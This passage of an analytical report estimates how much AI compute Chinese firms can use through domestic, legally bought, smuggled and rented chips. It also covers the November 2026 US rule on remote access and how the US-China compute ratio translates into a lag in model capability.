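Other Chinese companies have similar arrangements. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips equal about 34,000 H100e. At 2025 long-contract prices, $1.2 billion would rent them for two and a half to three years. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years. American cloud providers also rented directly to Chinese companies. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia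 Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered them Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

Nvidia began to restrict these rentals shortly before the government did. In early November 2026, it told its overseas cloud partners to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

### Three estimates in one unit

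Two of the published estimates include the number 670,000 but in different units, which makes the estimates look closer together than they are. The table converts them at 2.53 H100e per B300e.

| Estimate | Date | H100e | B300e |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, reported deals | May 2026 | 670,000 | 265,000 |
| ChinaTalk, median and range | Early 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 406,000 (237,000–711,000) |
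| Pilz and Khan, projection | End of 2026 | 1.70 million | 670,000 |
| King, everything open to rent | Chips sold by end of 2025 | about 9 million | 3.6 million |

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025:

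- Leaving out sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds reduces the total to about 16 million.
- Leaving out what the American frontier labs use reduces it to about 11 million.
- Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, some of which don't rent out their chips, reduces it to about 9 million.

The second step looks reasonable, because the roughly 5 million H100e it removes is close to the 4.5 million total of Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. But the remaining 9 million is the whole rental market outside the labs, including chips that banks, universities and start-ups around the world already use. It is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, and isn't evidence that they rent close to that much. King calls the 9 million figure "outsized" and thinks Chinese companies probably rent around 670,000 H100e, if the reports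 are accurate.

ChinaTalk's simulation also starts from known projects, including the ByteDance cluster in Johor, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects across Southeast Asia, and rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres. It gives each project a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for a few projects, such as INF Tech's, where the number of GPUs is known. The simulation then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

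That multiplier is a guess, but leaving it out would probably give a worse estimate, because journalists are unlikely to have found every rental. It would take about 20 deals the size of Tencent's to reach King's lower bound, and a neocloud with a few thousand chips could easily escape attention. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed. But a reported deal may include chips that aren't running yet, so King's lower bound isn't a strict minimum.

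Pilz and Khan's projection, published in December 2026, is 670,000 B300s, or about 1.7 million H100e. That is two and a half times King's lower figure of 670,000 H100e. Using the slower rating of a B300 outside a rack, the projection would be about 1.5 million H100e. The projection could be consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e, because it refers to a date about nine months later. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a rise from 1.03 million to 1.7 million H100e would mean that Chinese renters were roughly keeping pace with the market or falling slightly behind it.

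A range of 0.7 to 1.8 million H100e for 2026 is therefore consistent with all the evidence except King's ceiling, which measures something else. But the estimates aren't independent, because they rely on many of the same press reports.

Some chips counted as rented abroad may instead have been smuggled into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up inside China. They base this partly on trade data showing that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had average values of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what an AI server costs. If the 1.5 gigawatts is IT power, it would run between 1 million and 1.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025. An analyst who assumes that chips shipped to Malaysia are being used there by a Chinese tenant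 could be counting some of these smuggled chips as rented.

### Why nobody outside the providers knows

US law has not generally required cloud providers to report how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, and King knows of no provider that shares the figure with the government. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map these rentals, prompted by the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

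Even the provider may not know who the final user is, because a Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or from a reseller that rents from a larger cloud. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a "know your customer" rule that would have required cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks already do, but it never took effect. A narrower requirement applies to certain chips that can be sold to China under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026. Buyers of those chips must screen their own customers so that prohibited companies can't log in.

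In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports might expose individual cases, but they wouldn't show how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad in total. A provider that earns a lot from Chinese customers has little reason to report them, and an ordinary commercial rental wouldn't necessarily look like misuse.

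### Whether distance prevents training

Latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance, should have little effect on large training runs if the rented chips are all in one place. Training slows down when chips have to wait for one another's data, but if all the chips are in Johor, that wait is the same whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. The engineers send code and training data, then wait days or weeks for a model. ChinaTalk argues that latency probably prevents Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, but this confuses the delay between engineers and chips with the delay between chips.

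The training data is also small enough to send. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on about 35 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 31 hours. Distance would matter if a company split one training run between Malaysia and China, because the chips would have to exchange data across the sea.

The distance to data centres abroad would matter a little for chatbots. A signal in optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Johor and back in a straight line, and somewhat longer on a real cable route. DeepSeek's system on Huawei chips typically takes 277 milliseconds to start an answer, so most users would hardly notice the added delay.

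Companies' behaviour also contradicts the claim. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Tom's Hardware lists cross-border latency among the difficulties of renting Nvidia's new Rubin chips, along with limited allocations, queues and less freedom to customise the machines. But it says developers who can rent enough of them may train their models "without much hassle".

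A reader who replied to ChinaTalk suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than latency. That is plausible when a company wants to improve a model with its Chinese users' conversations, or to answer those users from Malaysia. The restrictions matter much less for training on public web pages, code or synthetic data. A company could also do the early stages of training abroad and the stages that use private data at home.

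Politics has been a stronger constraint than either. A company that rents abroad needs the US government's permission throughout the contract, and the government changed the terms of that permission in November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the rule on 16 November. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). The rule restricts the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. A company needs a licence to export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

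"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed used in US export rules. The limit is equivalent to different numbers of each chip:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's racks, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times the limit. Companies can't get around the limit just by dividing a cluster between buildings, because it also applies to the total across data centres networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent small amounts at many unconnected sites, but replacing even 670,000 H100e that way would take almost 900 sites, none of which could run a large training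 job.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will consider applications case by case.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files the required reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't let these companies rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

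The rule has at least two gaps. One is an exemption for commercial recommender systems. ByteDance and Alibaba both run such systems on a huge scale, and the same chips can train a language model. A regulator would need to know what software a data centre was running to check that a company was respecting the exemption. The other gap, which Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. The rule regulates exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the US.

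The rule should give the government better information. Data centres and exporters now have to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them, and BIS should learn from licence applications how much computing power some Chinese companies rent. None of this information has to become public, so outside estimates may not improve much.

The legality of some earlier rentals is now disputed too. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies already used remotely.

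### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let BIS regulate remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December.

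The bill would still add to the November rule. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing law doesn't clearly cover computing power rented through the cloud, and that the bill would settle BIS's authority over it. The bill could also help BIS regulate Chinese use of chips in the US, because the agency's authority would no longer depend on a chip leaving the country. The Senate version covers infrastructure services, in which a customer rents the machines themselves, but IAPS recommends a broader definition.

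### What has happened since the rule

The rule began to affect the market before any licence deadline. Banks and funds have delayed four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report described in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg had not found any cancelled deals. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Alibaba said the rule could affect its expansion abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

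China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the US enforces the rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 November the US nevertheless put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

These events mostly affect future capacity. Chips that ByteDance was renting in Johor in October may well still be running, so estimates for the end of 2026 needn't fall much. What happens after 17 February depends on licensing and enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, models one scenario in which the US lets Chinese companies keep renting, but through American hyperscalers, and another in which it enforces the controls strictly. Rhodium considers an inconsistent mix of the two most likely, partly because the White House is worried about Chinese retaliation.

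## Adding up China's compute and working out the ratio

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the compute that Chinese companies and institutions could use. The first counts chips, and the second works backwards from how much people in China use AI. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e.

### Counting chips

The first estimate adds four sources together.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
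|---|---|---|
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.82 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have just summed them. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range is about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

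Two newer estimates from Epoch AI would raise the total to about 3.25 million H100e. Its count of Huawei's 910C sales adds about 200,000, and its median estimate of smuggled compute is about 210,000 higher than ChinaTalk's.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e in smuggled chips would raise the total to between 3.4 and 4.2 million. This estimate excludes the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). Some of the difference from ChinaTalk's count may be chips that arrived later. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone.

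Another published total is much lower, most likely because it leaves out chips rented abroad. A summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 to ChinaTalk's figures for Chinese-designed and legally bought chips gives 2.02 million, and smuggled chips make up 33% of that.

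Smuggled and rented chips are the two sources of Chinese compute that outsiders know least about. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated in November that together they made up almost half of China's total. Their share is 52% using ChinaTalk's median estimates.

### Counting workloads

The second estimate starts with the computing power China would need to run all its AI services if no chip were ever idle. ChinaTalk puts this at 237,000 H100e. The largest part, about 50,000, serves businesses that build AI models into their own software. Systems that recommend videos and products take 30,000. The author is least confident in the figure for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which is 45,000.

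The 50,000 figure involves a lot of guesswork. OpenAI has reported that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers would need at least 41,000 H100e. It then guesses how much OpenAI's competitors add and puts Chinese demand at 40% of the American total.

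Real services have quiet hours and keep capacity spare for busy ones, so ChinaTalk assumes that inference chips are 55% busy on average. For training, it starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises this by half in case DeepSeek understated it. It then scales up to 20 Chinese developers of various sizes, plus video, image and self-driving models. Each training chip works for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours:

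- Inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
- Training: 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 = 128,000 H100e.

Together, China needs about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because the rest are in transit, being installed, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. The total depends almost entirely on this percentage:

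| Share of the whole fleet in use | China's total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk considers all three percentages plausible. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end. But the workload method would have agreed with any chip count between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so its agreement with the actual count is weak support.

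The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes spare inference capacity, as well as training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year. On average, only 237,000 H100e of inference chips and 34,000 H100e of training chips are in use. Dividing that 271,000 by 20% gives 1.36 million H100e, about half the published total.

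The division would make sense if the 20% were the share of purchased chips that operators have installed. But Epoch AI's assumptions about deployment lag imply that 60% to 80% of the world's chips were running at the end of 2025. Dividing 558,000 by those percentages gives only 700,000 to 930,000.

The earlier inputs are also very rough. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 16 times the rate it uses for businesses. Smaller models for casual users may explain some of the gap, but Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C also implies about 9 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, business use would need fewer than 5,000 H100e instead of 50,000.

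The training figure is more likely to be too low. ChinaTalk allows for failed runs and experiments, but its allowance may be too small, since final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax. If Chinese developers need four times as much training compute as ChinaTalk assumes, the training chips alone come to about 510,000 H100e.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes totals for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, in exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so one exaFLOPS at 16 bits equals about 1,010 H100e.

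| Date | Official total (exaFLOPS) | H100e, if counted at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | 91,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |

The first two figures come from the industry ministry. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the first, and Gu (2025) cites the second in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. The National Data Administration published the third, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A deputy industry minister announced the fourth in April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

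There are several reasons to be cautious about treating the March 2026 figure as confirmation of ChinaTalk's count of 1.82 million H100e inside China, even though the two appear to agree well.

The official series can't have measured the same thing throughout, because it shows China's AI compute growing almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, which is not possible. One possible explanation is that the figure of 90 counted 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform many times more slowly than 16-bit ones. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says the March 2026 total counts 16-bit operations.

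Even at 16 bits, chips have two ratings. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses "dense" ratings, which assume the chip performs every calculation. Nvidia also advertises ratings twice as high, for models in which the chip can skip many zeros. If Chinese data centres reported the higher ratings, 1,882 exaFLOPS would equal only about 950,000 H100e.

The official total also grew suspiciously fast in late 2025, rising by 810,000 H100e in six months. Huawei produced less than 650,000 H100e in all of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled that year is 480,000, so half a year's supply was probably nearer 600,000. Some of the increase may have come from counting more data centres.

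It is also unclear which chips the government knows about. By March 2026 its national monitoring platform had connected about 72% of the official capacity, according to CGTN. Companies with smuggled chips may prefer not to report them. The official total is consistent with 1 to 2 million H100e inside China, but it doesn't measure what Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why five American labs against all of China gives 2 to 1

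Adding Epoch AI's medians for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI gives 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Dividing by ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million gives an American lead of 2.2 to 1, the lowest ratio anyone could get from these estimates without changing them.

The comparison is badly matched because the American figure covers only working chips used by five labs, while the Chinese figure covers every chip that anyone in China has, including those that have broken or are not yet running. The Chinese figure also includes chips used to recommend videos on Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), chips used to analyse surveillance footage and chips owned by universities.

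Most of the compute outside China doesn't count toward the labs' total either. The five labs had 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were working worldwide, and OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. The compute outside the five labs was used for recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, free-to-download models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

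If the five largest Chinese labs also used 38% to 51% of their country's compute, they would have had 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e, and the leading US labs would have had 4 to 6 times as much. Nobody knows whether the Chinese share is similar, but this is a fairer comparison than the ratio of 2 to 1.

The labs' share of world compute is also rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If American labs take a growing share of their country's chips and Chinese labs don't, the ratio between labs will rise faster than the ratio between countries.

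To compare countries, ChinaTalk sets its total for China against the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. China could use about a seventh of that. If American users had all the rest, the US lead would be about 6 to 1. The actual lead was smaller because companies in Europe, Japan and the Gulf also use AI chips.

### Pilz and Khan's projections for the end of 2026

Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan compare similar groups on each side in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published in December 2026. For the end of the year, they project these American leads:

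- 10 to 1 between the five largest labs in each country, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 6 and 18.
- 6.2 to 1 between the same labs by memory bandwidth.
- 11 to 1 between the chips located in each country.
- 8.1 to 1 between the chips that each country's companies use.

The last two differ mainly because of rented chips. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts toward neither country's total if chips are counted by location, but toward China's if they are counted by user. By ChinaTalk's figures, counting by user raises China's total from 1.8 to 2.8 million H100e, which by itself would cut the ratio by 36%. Pilz and Khan's ratio falls by only 26%, perhaps because American companies also use chips in other countries.

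US labs' lead over Chinese labs is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, partly because China has so many H20s. The memory bandwidth ratio of 6.2 is the better guide to inference, and the ratio of 10 is the better guide to training.

The 8.1 ratio can be checked against other estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China, Huawei's expected 0.9 million in 2026 and Pilz and Khan's projection of 1.7 million rented abroad add up to 4.4 million. Multiplying that by 8.1 puts American companies' compute at about 36 million. If world compute grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach about 52 million, and the American share will be 69%. That is plausible, since the five largest American data-centre owners had 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The check isn't fully independent, because it uses Pilz and Khan's own rental figure, and it leaves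 out chips smuggled in 2026.

If both estimates are right, China fell further behind during the year. The US lead, measured by who uses the compute, was at most about 6 to 1 when ChinaTalk made its count, and Pilz and Khan expect it to be 8.1 to 1 by December.

### How definitions change the ratio

Other analysts give similar figures for the US lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a report from the research group Forethought, uses a US-to-China ratio of 9 to 1. Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, gives "roughly seven times" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

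The table puts these figures beside others that measure something different. All use arithmetic speed except where stated.

| What is compared | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five US labs and all of China | End of 2025 and early 2026 | 2.2 to 1 |
| One leading lab on each side (Parrack) | October 2026 | about 3.5 to 1 |
| All chips China can't use and all it can | End of 2025 and early 2026 | 6 to 1 |
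| Five labs on each side, by memory bandwidth (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 | 6.2 to 1 |
| Both countries (Freedom Frequency) | November 2026 | about 7 to 1 |
| Chips by nationality of user (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 | 8.1 to 1 |
| Both countries (Parrack) | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Five labs on each side (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 | 10 to 1 |
| Chips by location (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 | 11 to 1 |
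| Chips owned by five US companies and by all Chinese companies (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | about 14 to 1 |
| New chips, without exports or smuggling (Institute for Progress) | During 2026 | 31 to 1 |
| US output and Huawei's output (Hudson Institute) | During 2026 | 43 to 111 to 1 |

The ownership ratio is high because Epoch AI's figure for China, just over 5% of the world's compute, leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under their foreign owners.

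The last two rows are high for a different reason. They count only the chips that each country makes or gets in one year, not the ones it already had. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an IFP estimate of 6.89 million B300e for American production in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei, about 350,000, would reduce the ratio to about 20 to 1.

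Ratios for new chips also respond much faster to policy changes. The Institute for Progress expected its 31 to 1 ratio to fall below 4 to 1 if the US allowed China to buy the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The ratio of total stocks would have changed much less in a single year, because both countries would have kept their older chips.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

The gap between individual companies can be far larger or smaller than the gap between countries. DeepSeek's reported allocation of Huawei chips is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s at its founder's conversion rate. OpenAI had more than 170 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

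This ratio is incomplete because DeepSeek also uses an unknown number of Nvidia chips. If it had 100,000 H100e in total, OpenAI's lead would be 17 to 1. DeepSeek's V3 training run is an even worse guide to the ratio, because DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users. By rated speed, OpenAI's chips could supply the run's 2.788 million chip-hours in about 96 minutes.

Parrack's 3.5 to 1 must refer to a much larger Chinese company, and it is hard to reconcile with Pilz and Khan's 10 to 1. OpenAI had 28% of the five American labs' compute at the end of 2025. If it has kept that share and the American labs together lead the five Chinese labs by 10 to 1, OpenAI alone has 2.8 times as much compute as the Chinese labs combined. If OpenAI also has 3.5 times as much as a single Chinese company, that company has about 80% of the Chinese labs' total. At 6 to 1, the bottom of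 Pilz and Khan's range, it would have about half, which is more plausible for a company as large as ByteDance.

### Which unknown facts matter most

Pilz and Khan's four ratios run from 6.2 to 11, so their choice of definition changes the answer by a factor of 1.8. Their 80% interval for the lead between labs is wider, running from 6 to 18, a factor of three. The 2 to 1 ratio results almost entirely from the definition used, but once analysts compare similar groups and count all of their chips, uncertainty about the facts matters more than the definition.

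The effect of each fact is easiest to see in the simple country comparison, which divides the chips China can't use by those it can. Moving one of ChinaTalk's four sources across its 90% range, and leaving the others at their medians, changes the 6 to 1 as follows:

| Source of Chinese compute | Lead if the source is small | Lead if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 7.3 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
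| Smuggled | 6.7 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Designed in China | 7.0 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Bought legally | 6.2 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |

Rentals have the largest overall effect on the ratio, but smuggling could reduce the lead slightly more. If rentals and smuggling are both at the top of their ranges, the lead is 3.4 to 1, and if both are at the bottom, it is 8.3 to 1. Better figures for legal purchases would make the estimate only slightly more precise.

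The ratio between labs also depends heavily on how much of China's compute its leading labs use, which is unknown. The American labs' lead at the end of 2025 was 5.4 to 1 if China's five largest labs used 40% of ChinaTalk's total, but only 2.7 to 1 if they used 80%. The same uncertainty about American labs matters less, because the five labs' total varies only from 5.6 to 7.1 million H100e across Google DeepMind's whole 90% range.

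ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have large businesses that compete with their AI labs for chips, and licence applications under the new US rule are unlikely to show how each company divides its chips between the two.

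## Why a large lead in compute has produced a smaller lead in models

To convert a gap in compute into time, one can ask how long ago the leader had as much as the follower has now:

Months behind = 12 × log(lead) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a 10-to-1 lead in compute equals about 20 months of growth, and at OpenAI's threefold rate it equals about 25. OpenAI itself took a similar time to grow tenfold, passing a tenth of its end-of-2025 compute around May 2024, about 19 months earlier.

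Most estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind US models. If compute grows fourfold a year, that gap would correspond to US labs having just 1.6 to 2.5 times as much compute. Oddly, many of the best Chinese models also come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which probably have much less compute than ByteDance or Alibaba.

### How far behind Chinese models are

| Measure | Follower | Lag |
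|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
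| Epoch's method, applied by scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 3 months |

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, giving more credit for success on harder ones. By this index, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The second row compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the open models trailed by 8 points on average, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The measured lag was only four months, so the leaders must have been improving faster than their trend.

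CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, tested models on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, across five fields. On its scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 92% of the time on a task where the DeepSeek model has an even chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, then eight months old, according to CAISI's results, but about as good as models two months old according to the results DeepSeek chose to publish.

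The July estimates for Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, who calculated a preliminary Epoch score from the first results. The Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag partly because 58% of it is agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The newest figure, for K3.1 Pro, is from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which also reports that the model scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

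Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. These are differences in test scores, which give little indication of how far behind in time the Chinese models are. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 3 percentage points on one mathematics contest, because both models got nearly everything right, but by 34 on translating software between programming languages.

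All the lags in the table measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Chinese models may take a different amount of time to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026.

### One model needs only a small share of a country's chips

A country with a tenth of the compute can still train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed does about 400 trillion calculations per second. Ten thousand of them could have trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 12 days, and 100,000 could have trained GPT-5 in 19 days. Those 100,000 H100s would be less than 4% of the compute in ChinaTalk's count for China.

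Z.ai and MiniMax also seem to have put a larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs than OpenAI did. If a Chinese lab's share is twice as large, a tenfold gap in R&D compute becomes a fivefold gap in the final run, which is a lag of 14 months instead of 20. This leaves the lab with less compute for experiments, so the approach works only if it can learn from other labs' experiments.

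Having fewer customers is a smaller advantage for Chinese labs. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they may need fewer chips to serve paying users. But American labs already put half or more of their compute into R&D. If a Chinese lab put in 80%, and an American rival with ten times as much total compute put in 50% to 70%, the American lab would still have six to nine times as much compute for R&D.

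### Methods spread, and followers can skip failed experiments

Better methods let a lab get the same result with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a given amount of compute achieves what would have taken about 2.8 times as much a year earlier, and growth in chips adds to that gain.

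If Chinese labs get each new method at the same time as American ones, they are behind only in compute. Frontier models improve through both more compute and more efficient methods. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, the combined growth is about 11-fold a year, so a tenfold gap in compute puts Chinese labs about 11 months behind, rather than the 20 months it would be if only compute were growing. If methods take six months to reach China, the gap is about 14 months.

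Methods seem to spread quickly, since DeepSeek's R1 was only about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. scaling01 argues that catching up is easier than leading because the leaders have already shown which direction works. A follower doesn't have to repeat the experiments that failed. But Chinese labs also publish much of their work, so American labs can borrow from them and keep some of their lead.

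Someone still needs compute to discover the methods, and the evidence on how much is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s. But among the innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required doubled every year.

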